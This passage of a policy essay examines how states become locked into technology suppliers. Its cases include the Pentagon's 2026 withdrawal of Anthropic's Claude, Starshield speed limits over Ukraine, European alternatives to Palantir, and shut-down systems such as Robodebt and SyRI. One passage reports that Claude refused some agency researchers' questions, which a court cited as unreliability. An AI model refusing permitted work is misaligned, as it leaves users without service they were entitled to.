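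The paper bases its account of how lock-in escalates on what it calls "detailed scenarios", which run from one person's declining skills to the failure of national infrastructure. A scenario can reveal an overlooked weak point, but it cannot show how likely the failure is. Measurements, however, could confirm or refute the claim that lock-in has already begun. The colonoscopy studies provide such evidence for individual skill, but their findings disagree. For states, the British government's reluctance to leave Palantir in 2027 is a sign of dependence, though that dependence may be temporary. The forecast of irreversible national dependence therefore goes well beyond what anyone has measured.

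### If AI makes leaving cheaper

The economic theory of switching costs dates from a time when people had to rewrite programs and convert records by hand. AI can now do much of this work. A ministry that once needed three years to move its police records might give an AI system the old code, the new supplier's documentation and a sample of the data, and have a working draft of the migration in weeks. If AI makes switching easier faster than growing dependence makes it harder, states could become less locked in over time.

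This objection is strong for supplier replacement. Suppose AI reduces the one-off cost from 30 to 10 and lets the new supplier take over in six months. If the state has the same yearly loss of 10 during the changeover, replacement costs 10 + 10 × 0.5 = 15. The state should then switch, even after years of dependence, if a new supplier would end the harm worth 60. The old supplier would have to moderate its prices because it would know the state could leave.

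Even with good conversion software, a supplier that owns the data format or the sensors can refuse access. Somebody must also check the converted data, because an error in police records could send an officer to the wrong address. A dependent organisation is likely to lack people who can do this. As AI writes more of the software, checking could become the slowest part of a migration.

The objection is much weaker for a return to human operation. If AI cuts the one-off cost from 30 to 20 but the state still needs six years to recruit and train officers, the cost of leaving is 20 + 10 × 6 = 80, and the state remains locked in. AI might also shorten the training, for instance with realistic simulations and individual tutoring. The writing study suggests that practice with AI can improve later work without it. To make leaving worthwhile in this example, AI would have to cut the six years to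 less than four and teach the officers to work without the system that trained them.

Easy switching between suppliers may even encourage dependence on AI in general. A minister who knows she can replace any supplier within six months has less reason to worry about signing the first contract, and less reason to pay for officers who could take over if the AI systems had to be withdrawn. After several easy changes of supplier, her successor might have excellent contract terms and a competitive market, but no staff left who can do the work without AI.

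## What happened when military technology was withdrawn

In 2026 the Pentagon changed AI suppliers while it was using the old supplier's product in a war. The change left a detailed record because the supplier sued and the government had to disclose its reasons in court.

### The dispute over Claude

The product was Claude, a large language model from the American company Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used it since 2024. In March 2026 Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The military used Claude mainly to sift through intelligence reports, summarise them and find patterns faster than an analyst could.

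The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction on military use of Claude and to accept a clause allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, which barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans.

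Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, warned in a memo of 2 March that the company could disable Claude, or change its behaviour, in the middle of an operation. He added that Anthropic wanted an "approval role" in operational decisions. He later said that Anthropic's leaders had stated at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. No commander wants to ask a company for permission during an attack, so the objection is understandable even if no such call ever took place.

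Anthropic answered that its limits came from what it knew about the model. It did not think Claude could carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and it believed AI enabled a kind of surveillance that existing law had not foreseen. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had never objected to a particular military operation. He also offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

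On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally keeps for firms with ties to foreign adversaries, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions. The court later remarked that using this law would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security rather than a threat to it. The threat to compel supply suggests that the Pentagon relied heavily on Claude at the time.

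Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February.

Hegseth also said Anthropic would keep providing its services for up to six months, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if the company was unhelpful during the transition. The Pentagon could therefore look for a substitute while Claude was still running, and so avoided much of the transition gap. A state whose supplier had gone bankrupt or sided with an enemy would not have this advantage.

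### Seven months instead of six

In early March the Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, ordered commanders to remove Anthropic's products from all systems within 180 days. CBS News reports that the order covered systems for nuclear weapons, missile defence and cyber warfare. Contractors had to stop using the products in their defence work by the same deadline. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and she would consider them only for "mission-critical activities" for which "no viable alternative exists". Units also had to submit a plan for reducing the risk with their requests. The Pentagon was evidently not sure that every unit could manage without Anthropic's products.

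Many users did not want to give up Claude. In a March Reuters report carried by Military Times, a contractor called it the best model available and said that xAI's Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Some staff were delaying the change because they were still building automated workflows with Claude. One federal agency's chief information officer planned to go slowly, expecting a settlement before the deadline. That expectation was reasonable, because on 4 March, the day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk, Michael had emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close".

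The resistance fits Pierson's observation that people who have adapted to an arrangement have reasons to defend it. Individual offices could slow the withdrawal by waiting, without a lobby or a vote in Congress, and could tell themselves that they were saving the government from doing the work twice.

Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement for an existing system could take 12 to 18 months. If the whole change had taken that long, the Pentagon would have finished between February and August 2027.

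Officials say the transition finished much sooner. By 1 May the Pentagon had agreed to use models and services from xAI, Google and six other technology companies on classified systems (Harris and Cho, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*). On 10 September Michael told reporters that "about 90%" of the transition was complete and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). On 5 October the Pentagon told the BBC that it had stopped using Anthropic's products, and it gave MeriTalk the same statement.

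Hegseth's six-month deadline expired on 27 August, and the announcement came 39 days later. Accounts date Davies's memo to either 5 or 6 March, so the delay measured against that memo was 34 or 33 days. The whole withdrawal took 220 days, a little over seven months. Saunders may have overestimated how long certification takes, or the Pentagon may have hurried it because of the war.

### Was Claude really gone?

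The BBC had asked about Claude because people familiar with the matter, including former defence officials and contractors, said that the Pentagon was still using it. According to the BBC's report, republished by MyJoyOnline, they said the Pentagon had used Claude as recently as the week before for research, intelligence gathering and operations against Iran. They also described Claude as part of Maven. Michael had said in September that all the Maven work had moved to other models "months ago".

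Both accounts could be true. The BBC's sources said that Claude was in use in the last week and that the military had used it through Maven, but it is not clear from the report whether Claude was still in Maven that week. It might have been out of Maven by the summer but still used for the remaining 10% of the work. If it was still in Maven in late September, Michael was wrong by months.

Neither side is neutral. Michael had staked his reputation on the change, and contractors who build on Claude have reason to stress how hard it is to remove. Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University and former defence official, told the BBC that the delay showed such systems were not "plug and play".

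In late October, Toh and Mullins (2026) still doubted that the Pentagon had found an adequate replacement for Claude (*The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). But their account of its struggle to remove Claude relies on press reports from March, when the work had barely begun.

Michael later gave a better reason for doubt. When CNBC asked him on 20 November whether the Pentagon was using Claude at all, he replied that it was not using Claude for "sort of war activities", supply chain activities or the things Anthropic refused to do, according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). This denial is narrower than the October statement that all use had ceased.

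One possible exception is Mythos, an Anthropic model especially good at finding weaknesses in software. In May, Michael called it "a separate national security moment". The California court cites news reports that the National Security Agency, part of the Pentagon, began deploying Mythos around April, less than two months into the phase-out. The court saw this as evidence that the government did not really consider Anthropic a saboteur. The deployment also suggests that officials find it easier to ban a supplier than to turn down its next product when they badly want what it does.

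### Who does the work now

The Pentagon replaced its AI supplier but kept using AI for the work. Michael said soldiers now use OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok in Maven. For a time, staff did some tasks themselves. Reuters quotes an official who said in March that staff were searching large datasets by hand in Microsoft Excel, a task Claude had previously done.

The case therefore provides good evidence that a large military can drop one AI company within months, but almost none on whether it could operate without AI. The Pentagon would need many more analysts to match Maven's output without AI, and the events of 2026 did not test whether it could find them.

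The quality of the replacements is uncertain. Michael said that soldiers preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found Grok much faster than both. The contractor who complained about Grok spoke six months earlier, and the models had changed since. Neither man offered measurements. Another official told Vincent that with Claude at home he could do in 20 minutes what took four hours on government computers. He blamed the government platform, which did not let him build agents or connect AI to his inbox, so his complaint is weak evidence about how the models compare.

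Developers had used Claude to build parts of Maven, and a source told Reuters that Palantir would have to rebuild them. Other developers stood to lose the AI agents they had made to search large amounts of data. These are one-off costs in the previous section's withdrawal test. The yearly loss during the gap was probably small because Claude kept running until its successors were ready.

The Pentagon also had several willing suppliers whose models could do similar work. But it had made switching harder by relying on a single model on its classified networks, which Michael called a mistake regardless of the dispute. A state that had bought a system with no close substitute would probably have needed much longer to replace it, even with the same determination.

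The Pentagon kept Maven, the platform of which Claude was one component. Maven holds the data from sensors and other sources, and the tools that turn the data into recommendations. Toh and Mullins point out that Palantir owns the platform and licenses it to the military, although taxpayers paid for its development.

Google was the Pentagon's main partner on the programme behind Maven until 2018, when it pulled out because thousands of employees protested. Palantir quickly took over the contract, but the programme was only a year old then. Removing Palantir from a platform with more than 100,000 users would be far harder than removing either Google or Claude.

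### What the courts decided

Hegseth had used two laws against Anthropic, and the company challenged them in separate courts. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it, which violated the First Amendment, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that the first law covers sabotage by an adversary, and that there was no evidence Anthropic would sabotage its own model. She objected to the breadth of the penalties, which applied to every federal agency and to contractors' non-military business with Anthropic.

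On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the second law by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's finding that the Pentagon had "ample support" for regarding Claude as a national security risk. *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), by the law firm Steptoe, attributes the different outcome to the majority's view that the second law covers a product that might fail in use, whatever its maker intended. The judges did not dispute that the first law requires a bad motive. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought both laws required malice.

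The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer some questions from researchers at one agency as evidence of unreliability. Judge Lin had noted that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem.

The Pentagon can therefore keep excluding Claude, while the California ruling against the wider restrictions stands. Anthropic asked the appeals court on 13 October to reconsider, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as still open in mid-November.

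Neither ruling cast doubt on the Pentagon's right to stop buying from Anthropic, and Judge Lin said explicitly that it could choose any AI supplier it liked. The litigation is more informative about the danger Michael described in his memo, that a supplier might withdraw.

Anthropic gave unrebutted evidence that it could not reach, alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. It also could not see what soldiers asked Claude or technically enforce its two limits, which existed only in the contract. A new version of Claude has to replace the old one completely, and the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it first. The government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the installed model. But the appeals court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation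 Upheld* (2026).

On this evidence, Anthropic could not have switched Claude off during the Iran war. It could have declined to provide the next version, and the Pentagon would have gradually fallen behind as rivals adopted better models. A supplier that controls the machines or the connection can cut off access much faster.

### A speed limit over Ukraine

Ukraine experienced such a withdrawal in October 2026, when its drones began to lose their connection to Starshield, a satellite communications service. Starshield is not an AI system, but a supplier could limit an AI system in the same way if it ran in the supplier's data centre or depended on the supplier's satellites.

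Starshield is the military counterpart of Starlink, the satellite internet service run by Elon Musk's SpaceX. Ukrainian forces put terminals on some drones so operators can stay in contact with them far beyond ordinary radio range, as The Indian Express' *How Starlink, Starshield pause exposed Ukraine's drone warfare vulnerability* (2026) explains. Standard Starlink terminals on drones work only up to about 160 kilometres an hour, so drone units use Starshield for missions that require higher speeds.

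On 14 October Starshield also began to fail at around 160 kilometres an hour. Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) reports a presidential adviser's statement that the armed forces had no warning and that several missions failed. One commander released a video of two drones that lost their connection while climbing and could not continue.

*Ukraine's military Starlink is working again, Kyiv says*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, describes how the Starlink disruption affected Ukraine's drone operations. Crews had to choose between losing the connection and flying so slowly that Russian forces could shoot the drones down more easily. Interceptor drones could not catch the jet-powered drones that Russia was sending against Kyiv and other cities, and Ukraine's strikes on Russian supply lines also suffered. Ukrainian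 drone units and Russian military bloggers both said the disruption had given Russian troops a reprieve. The bloggers' agreement makes the Ukrainian account more credible, because Kyiv had an obvious interest in describing the damage as severe.

The limits lasted ten days. Trump said on 22 October that the problem was over, but Ukrainian officials still saw restrictions the next day. Krasnolutska reports in *Ukraine says Starlink speed limits lifted after disruptions to military ops* that Ukraine's defence ministry measured stable connections at more than 400 kilometres an hour on 24 October.

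Ukraine got the service back through political pressure, having found no technical way around the limits in those ten days. President Volodymyr Zelensky pressed American officials, members of Congress from both parties asked questions, and Trump called Musk on 21 October to ask him to restore the service, according to US officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal. A country with less political support in Washington might have waited longer.

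### Who decides?

Nobody accepts responsibility for the October limits. The Wall Street Journal reported that Musk authorised them. Musk said that the US government owns and controls Starshield, and that any limits are up to the military and ultimately the president. Trump said he had not ordered them. *Ukraine's Starlink satellite speeds restored after a week of front-line disruption* (Blann and Morton, 2026) reports that Hegseth and Secretary of State Marco Rubio denied that the administration was involved, while Vice President JD Vance hinted that the White House had coordinated with Musk. The Pentagon declined to investigate.

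Musk also gave reasons for restricting Ukraine's connections. He accused its forces of breaking the terms of Starlink's commercial service by using it for offensive drone strikes, and said that SpaceX had closed this "loophole". A Ukrainian presidential adviser replied that Starlink physically could not support medium- and long-range attack drones, according to Mint's *Ukraine says Starshield back to normal after week-long disruption*. Musk separately indicated that he feared Russia might shoot down SpaceX's satellites.

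The limits began while Trump was pressing Ukraine to stop bombing Russian oil refineries, and senior Ukrainian officials suspect the limits were a means of pressure. The timing supports their suspicion but does not prove it.

When the service failed, Ukraine could measure the speed at which its drones lost contact, but it could not tell who had set the limit. It was badly placed to find out because the service depends on contracts between SpaceX and the Pentagon, and Ukraine is not the customer. On the day the service returned, Kyiv had still received no explanation from the United States, according to a Ukrainian official cited by Hindustan Times.

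On 12 November Zelensky complained again, saying that a limit of 161 kilometres an hour had been in force for several days along the whole front and in occupied territory. He said Russian drones had already hit targets because Ukrainian interceptors were too slow, according to Meduza's *Zelensky says Starshield again being restricted at the front* (2026). SpaceX denied the claim, telling Ars Technica, "This is false. There has been no change," according to The Vanguard USA's *Zelensky Says Starshield Limits Are Back; SpaceX Denies It* (2026). The October limits ended on the 24th, but in mid-November there was still no agreed account of the second disruption or of whether it had ended.

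A limit on connection speed is harder to respond to than a complete shutdown. Ukraine's terminals still worked, so the first failures could have been technical faults, and a supplier can deny a partial restriction more easily than a total one. But the remaining service was too slow for the missions that had made Starshield worth having. A supplier of AI for air defence could do similar damage by delaying the system's responses by a few seconds.

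### Europe looks for a substitute for Palantir

European defence ministries have similar worries about Palantir. Several are trying to avoid relying on the company for critical military functions, according to a Reuters report of 16 November carried by CNA. Their timetables give some idea of how long it takes to build an alternative to Maven.

France is developing a platform called Arcadia with several suppliers. The French procurement agency plans to award at least some contracts by the end of 2026 and to have a field-ready version by mid-2027. Germany wants to deploy its own platform from 2027 and has a shortlist that excludes Palantir, according to a person familiar with the matter. The Netherlands already uses some Palantir software and wants a European alternative within two years. Its procurement minister, Derk Boswijk, said that Europe had plenty of knowledge but that this knowledge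 was "very fragmented".

The person familiar with Germany's plans said that none of the shortlisted systems would match Palantir's, but that they should achieve about 80 per cent of what Germany needs within a year. This is one anonymous estimate, and how much the shortfall matters depends on what is missing. An army can manage without convenient displays and faster reports, but being unable to combine radar, drone and satellite data during an attack would be a serious weakness.

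Of these three countries, only the Netherlands is described as a current user that wants to leave. Germany and France are mainly trying to avoid becoming dependent, which should be easier because they have fewer workflows to rebuild and fewer users to retrain. All three plan to replace the supplier or do something equivalent, and none proposes to return the analysis to staff officers working manually.

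NATO's use of Maven makes it harder for member states to leave the system. The alliance's military headquarters adopted Maven in 2025 and said in June 2026 that it was ready for routine use across the alliance. The German army's chief, Lieutenant General Christian Freuding, told a conference in November that his forces always fight in alliances and that their systems must work together. A German platform would therefore have to exchange data with Maven even if no German unit used it. This gives each ally a reason to buy what the others have, an example of the increasing returns to adoption that Arthur described.

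NATO's top commander, US General Alexus Grynkewich, told Reuters that he had yet to find anything that combined such diverse data so flexibly. He was comparing a finished product with systems still in development. The German company Helsing unveiled a competitor, Clarity, in November and says it could supply a first version to Germany's brigade in Lithuania within months. That version would be untested in war, and NATO officials warn that Russia could be able to attack the alliance by 2029. If they are right, a country that needs two years to build a substitute and a third to make it reliable has little time to spare.

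Palantir tells European governments that NATO's version of Maven has no "kill switch", which would mean the company could not turn it off remotely. But a user can also lose the use of a system if the people who maintain it leave.

### The Afghan air force after its mechanics left

The Afghan air force lost its foreign maintenance contractors in 2021. The US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which audited American spending in the country, had warned that the force depended on them. Contractors did all the maintenance on its Black Hawk helicopters and C-130 transport planes. In early 2021, American advisers told SIGAR that without contractors, none of the force's aircraft could remain effective in combat for more than a few months.

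In its February 2020 agreement with the Taliban, the United States promised to withdraw contractors along with the troops. Most of the contractors left in the spring and early summer of 2021. The readiness rate of the Black Hawks fell from 77% in April and May to 39% in June, according to SIGAR's July 2021 quarterly report. The Taliban took Kabul on 15 August.

The fall in readiness had other causes besides the departure of the mechanics. American air support was shrinking, so Afghan crews flew more missions and kept using aircraft well past when they were due for maintenance. The Taliban were also assassinating pilots. SIGAR's *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023) gives several reasons for the wider defeat, including the damage that the American withdrawal did to soldiers' morale. Still, the advisers had predicted the fall in readiness, and it came within weeks.

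An earlier change of equipment had made the Afghan air force more dependent on contractors. Afghan mechanics could do most of the work on the Russian-made Mi-17 helicopter themselves. From 2017 the United States began to replace the Mi-17s with more modern Black Hawks, which few Afghans could repair, and the Afghan government lost much of its ability to maintain its helicopters without contractors. American planners did not expect the air force to sustain itself until at least 2030, but the contractors left about nine years before then.

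When the Pentagon replaced Claude, Anthropic stayed until other companies that were ready to do the same work had taken over. In Afghanistan, by contrast, the old supplier left before anyone had replaced it, and no other supplier had the people or the permission to step in while the war effort was collapsing.

Software does not wear out as a helicopter does, and an installed copy of Claude would behave the same way after a year without Anthropic's support. After losing its supplier, an AI system might therefore keep working longer than the Black Hawks did. But an enemy can repaint its vehicles, jam new frequencies or find a weakness in the code, and a targeting system that nobody can retrain or repair would gradually become less useful and more dangerous to rely on.

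| Case | Who withdrew | How long it took | What filled the gap | What was lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude at the Pentagon, 2026 | The user | 220 days, by the official account | Claude itself at first, then other AI models; some work by hand | Workflows and agents built on Claude; effect on quality unknown |
| Starshield in Ukraine, October 2026 | The supplier's side; nobody admits giving the order | No warning; limits lasted 10 days | Slower flights | Drones, missions and interceptions |
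| Palantir in the Netherlands, planned | The user | Up to 2 years | Dutch and other European software | Not yet known; Germany expects its own substitute to meet about 80% of needs within a year |
| Afghan air force, 2021 | The US government and its contractors | A few months | Afghan mechanics, too few and not fully trained | Black Hawk readiness fell from 77% to 39% |

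## Automated policing and benefit enforcement that was switched off

The Pentagon only changed its AI supplier, but some governments have shut down automated civil enforcement systems entirely. Australia, the Netherlands and Los Angeles did so in 2019 and 2020, and all three continued to check benefits or send out patrols.

### Debts from a yearly average

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. The tax office had records of people's yearly earnings, but their benefits depended on what they earned each fortnight. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

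Suppose a woman is out of work and claims benefits for the first half of the year, then earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights. Her yearly income is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. The scheme would treat her as having earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no income. It would then demand repayment unless she could prove the figure wrong, sometimes with payslips several years old.

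The system used simple division rather than AI in the modern sense, but it routinely produced decisions with little human checking. Australian newspapers reported that the welfare agency was sending about 20,000 letters a week, roughly as many cases as its staff had previously followed up in a year. Mortgage Business, a trade publication, puts the unlawful debts at A$1.73 billion, raised against more than 400,000 people between July 2015 and November 2019.

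By January 2017 complaints from recipients had reached the national press. In March a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals ruled that an average did not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, but it kept averaging in other cases. It stopped raising debts from averages alone on 19 November 2019, only after a recipient, Deanna Amato, had sued it in the Federal Court with the help of a legal aid service. Eight days later it conceded in court that her debt was unlawful. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, according to a summary by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator.

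The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined the lawyers, the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner as checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme. Australia therefore had outside oversight from the beginning, but ending Robodebt took a court that could bind the government in every case.

Australia gave up the bad calculation but kept automating the work with better data. Officials afterwards had to obtain evidence of what people had actually earned, and since December 2020 the agency has also used payroll data that employers send to the tax office each payday.

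### Lists of suspects and maps of crime

The Dutch system SyRI (System Risk Indication) linked government records on matters such as work, benefits, tax and housing to identify people who might be committing fraud. It only advised inspectors, who decided whether to investigate. Four local authorities had used it, according to DutchNews.nl's *Government's fraud algorithm SyRI breaks human rights, privacy law* (2020). OpenGlobalRights, a human rights publication, describes the neighbourhoods SyRI targeted as poor and marginalised.

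Civil rights groups sued in March 2018. The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020) explains that the court ruled on 5 February 2020 that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life. The American Society of International Law reports that the judges ordered the government to stop using SyRI. The local authorities probably lost little, since the newspaper de Volkskrant had reported in 2019 that SyRI had found no new cases of fraud. But the ruling did not forbid the state to link its files to detect fraud under a better law. In 2024 the Dutch senate approved a wider data-sharing law, which opponents call "Super SyRI".

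The Los Angeles police ran two prediction programmes. LASER, which began in 2011, identified places connected to gun and gang violence and listed people the police considered "chronic offenders". PredPol mapped small areas where it predicted crime, for officers to patrol. A campaign group, the Stop LAPD Spying Coalition, criticised the programmes in May 2018 and asked the department's inspector general to review them, according to MuckRock's *Eight years in, LAPD can't measure PredPol's effect on crime*.

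CBS News reports that the review found almost half of the listed chronic offenders had at most one arrest for a violent crime. The police chief, Michel Moore, ended LASER in April 2019, the day after the civilian oversight panel questioned such methods at a meeting. His spokesman told Government Technology that the data was "inconsistent".

Moore kept PredPol for another year, then ended its use in a memo that cited the city's financial crisis during the pandemic, not the activists' concerns, according to BuzzFeed News. Under its new strategy, the department still used crime data to decide where to send officers. It could drop PredPol immediately because its officers had never stopped patrolling and could choose their routes without it.

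| System | First public evidence or challenge | End | Time between | Who ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Press reports, January 2017 | November 2019 | 34 months | The government, while a recipient was suing it |
| SyRI | Lawsuit, March 2018 | February 2020 | 23 months | A court |
| LASER | Campaigners' report, May 2018 | April 2019 | 11 months | The police chief, after an audit |
| PredPol | The same report | April 2020 | 23 months | The police chief, citing money |

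All four systems ended within three years of these dates, but the people they affected had waited longer. LASER had run for about seven years before the campaigners' report, and Robodebt for 18 months before the press reports. For SyRI, the starting date in the table is that of the lawsuit, because the court ruled on the law itself without first finding that the system had harmed a particular person.

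These cases also cannot show how often governments stop harmful systems. Suppose governments run 100 harmful systems and stop five, each within two years of the first complaint. A researcher who studies only those five would miss the other 95 and conclude that harmful systems last at most two years after a complaint. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) covers 61 systems that public bodies paused or cancelled, often because of legal challenges or doubts about whether they worked. This larger sample gives better evidence of why governments stop systems, but it also leaves out the systems that kept running.

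The technology was also simple. An agency can use an average, a list or a map without reorganising itself around it, and none of these systems lasted long enough for an agency to lose everyone who remembered the old way of working. A government might find it much harder to give up a modern AI system that had handled whole cases for ten years.

### The face recognition ban in New Orleans

New Orleans banned police use of face recognition in December 2020. According to EPIC (2022), an American privacy group, the police had admitted that for years they hid their use of it from the city council. The ban lasted about 19 months, until the council voted 4–2 in July 2022 to let the police request face recognition when investigating violent crimes (Police Magazine, 2022).

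The reason was a surge in murders. New Orleans led the United States in murders halfway through 2022, according to the Security Industry Association's *As Cities Face Violent Crime Surge, Tide Is Changing* (2022). The association represents companies that sell such technology. The high murder rate does not show that the ban had made the city more dangerous, because murders had also risen in many American cities without a ban. EPIC and other groups told the council that the banned technologies had no demonstrated effect on crime. But the council had taken a tool away from the police, and that choice was hard to defend while murders were rising.

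The police did not follow the new rules either. Project NOLA, a private non-profit run by a former police officer, added live face recognition to its camera network in 2022. According to NPR (2025), the network has more than 5,000 cameras, which volunteers mount on their own property. Agaro (2025), writing for EPIC, counts more than 200 in New Orleans that can recognise faces. The system alerted police officers as soon as a camera spotted someone on a watch list, although the 2022 ordinance allowed face recognition only for searches in specific cases of violent crime. The police used the system secretly for two years, and it contributed to dozens of arrests, according to press reports cited by the ACLU, a civil liberties group.

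The police stopped the alerts in 2025, first in the French Quarter's district and then across the city. But they still used Project NOLA's cameras in the hunt for ten men who escaped from the city's jail in May, according to ASIS International's *Facial Recognition Technology in the Crosshairs*. Police superintendent Anne Kirkpatrick wanted the city to run its own live system, legally and with limits. Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025) reports that in August a council member withdrew an ordinance he had proposed to allow live face recognition, and that his spokesperson said it needed further study. Project NOLA's network was still running in December.

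The council could forbid the police to use the alerts, but it could not switch off the cameras or the software because it did not own them. The ban also relied on the police to report their own use, which they had already concealed once. A city that delegates surveillance to a private network may therefore struggle to tell whether its police have stopped using it.

### One ruling, two results

In Germany, one court ruling treated a police system already in use differently from one not yet in use. On 16 February 2023 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down provisions of state law in Hesse and Hamburg that let the police combine almost unlimited data, including data about people suspected of nothing, without requiring an identifiable danger. The two states' provisions had essentially the same wording.

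The Federal Constitutional Court immediately voided the Hamburg police's power to use automated data analysis, which they had never used. It let the Hesse police keep theirs until 30 September 2023 at the latest, under tighter conditions. They were using it thousands of times a year through hessenDATA, a platform that runs on Palantir's Gotham software. The court's *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023) justifies the transition period by the importance that legislators may attach to the power for police work in Hesse. *Information and resources on automated data analysis*, by GFF, the civil rights organisation behind the complaints, says more directly that Hesse got the transition period because the platform was already in use.

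Because Hesse was already using its platform, it could keep a power with the same constitutional defect as Hamburg's for up to seven and a half months. Hesse passed a new law in 2023, in time to avoid a gap, and kept the platform. The judges had accepted that such analysis could be lawful with stricter limits, so the platform's survival does not show that Hesse was unable to stop using it.

GFF argues that the new law still breaks the court's rules. Its complaints against Hesse and Bavaria were pending in mid-2026. North Rhine-Westphalia rewrote its law in late 2025, and in February 2026 the court declined to hear a complaint about it.

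Germany's federal government refused Palantir's software before its police had come to rely on it. In July 2023 the interior minister, Nancy Faeser, barred the federal police from using it and promised a public system instead. That system still did not exist in April 2025, according to *Polizeidatenbanken*, an article on the news site netzpolitik.org. A national police data store will not be ready before 2030, so the federal states asked for a temporary platform, according to heise online's *Federal Council calls for rapid deployment for the police*.

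### The Palantir contracts in late 2026

On 24 November 2026 North Rhine-Westphalia became the first German state to choose a replacement for Palantir's police software. It awarded a contract of up to seven years to Celonis, a Munich company, according to Reuters' *Kein Palantir* (2026). Palantir's contract continues until October 2027 to allow an orderly transition, according to UA.News' *North Rhine-Westphalia police to replace Palantir with Celonis*. The change should therefore take about 18 months from the opening of the tender in April 2026, with the old system running throughout.

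The interior ministry says that Celonis is cheaper, and the police should be able to run its software with their own staff, unlike Palantir's. According to Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Polizeisoftware in NRW*, Palantir, which did not bid, warned that German lives could depend on unproven software but gave no evidence. Celonis presented its police product only in October, so nobody yet knows how well it will work in daily use.

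The state is replacing its supplier and has ruled out giving up the technology. Its interior minister, Herbert Reul, said he would not take the technology away from investigators again, according to dpa's *Abkehr von Palantir*. About 1,700 officers had access to the Palantir platform. The regional head of a police union said in Kölner Stadt-Anzeiger's *Umstrittene Polizeisoftware* that people searching by hand could not come close to doing the same work. The state has also lifted its ban on AI in police data analysis, so its police may rely more on AI after leaving Palantir than before.

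Bavaria still uses Palantir's police software. Its contract runs out in April 2027, and the state plans to extend it by a year, according to dpa's *Bayern will Polizeisoftware-Vertrag mit Palantir verlängern*. The state says it cannot do without the software until a German or European product is ready. The contract allows four such extensions, which would take it to 2031. Bavaria took more than two years after signing to start using the software, so a one-year extension may not leave enough time to introduce a successor. The opposition Greens accuse the government of making itself dependent and preparing no alternative. After North Rhine-Westphalia's announcement, Bavaria repeated that it would stay with Palantir for now, the Bayerische Staatszeitung reports.

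Hesse is looking for a replacement before its contract ends in 2027. Baden-Württemberg signed only in March 2025, before its law allowed the police to use Palantir's software. A state official called the five-year contract a bridge until a European product was available, according to Stuttgarter Nachrichten's *Streit um Palantir-Vertrag*. The official reason, given in a petition reply published by the state parliament, the Landtag Baden-Württemberg, was that in urgent cases the police could hardly analyse their data in time with existing means, even with considerable effort.

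Baden-Württemberg's police had worked without the software until then, so they had not lost the ability to do so. The reply pointed to experience in Bavaria, Hesse and North Rhine-Westphalia, whose results had raised the standard that officials in Baden-Württemberg expected. According to the Bayerischer Landtag, Bavaria's framework contract also lets the federal government and every other state order the same software without a tender of their own. That ease of joining is another source of the increasing returns that Arthur described.

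A computer scientist quoted in Dagens PS's *Tyska Celonis satsar en miljard för att utmana omstridda Palantir* says the hardest part of leaving Palantir is combining data from different sources. The same article puts the North Rhine-Westphalian contract at €15 million, less than 5% of Palantir's revenue outside the United States in one quarter. A supplier with so little revenue at stake has little reason to make concessions to keep the customer.

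### Surveillance bought abroad

The German states import a foreign surveillance system, but they are rich, have independent courts and can buy from a domestic software industry. Many other governments that import such systems have fewer ways to stop using them.

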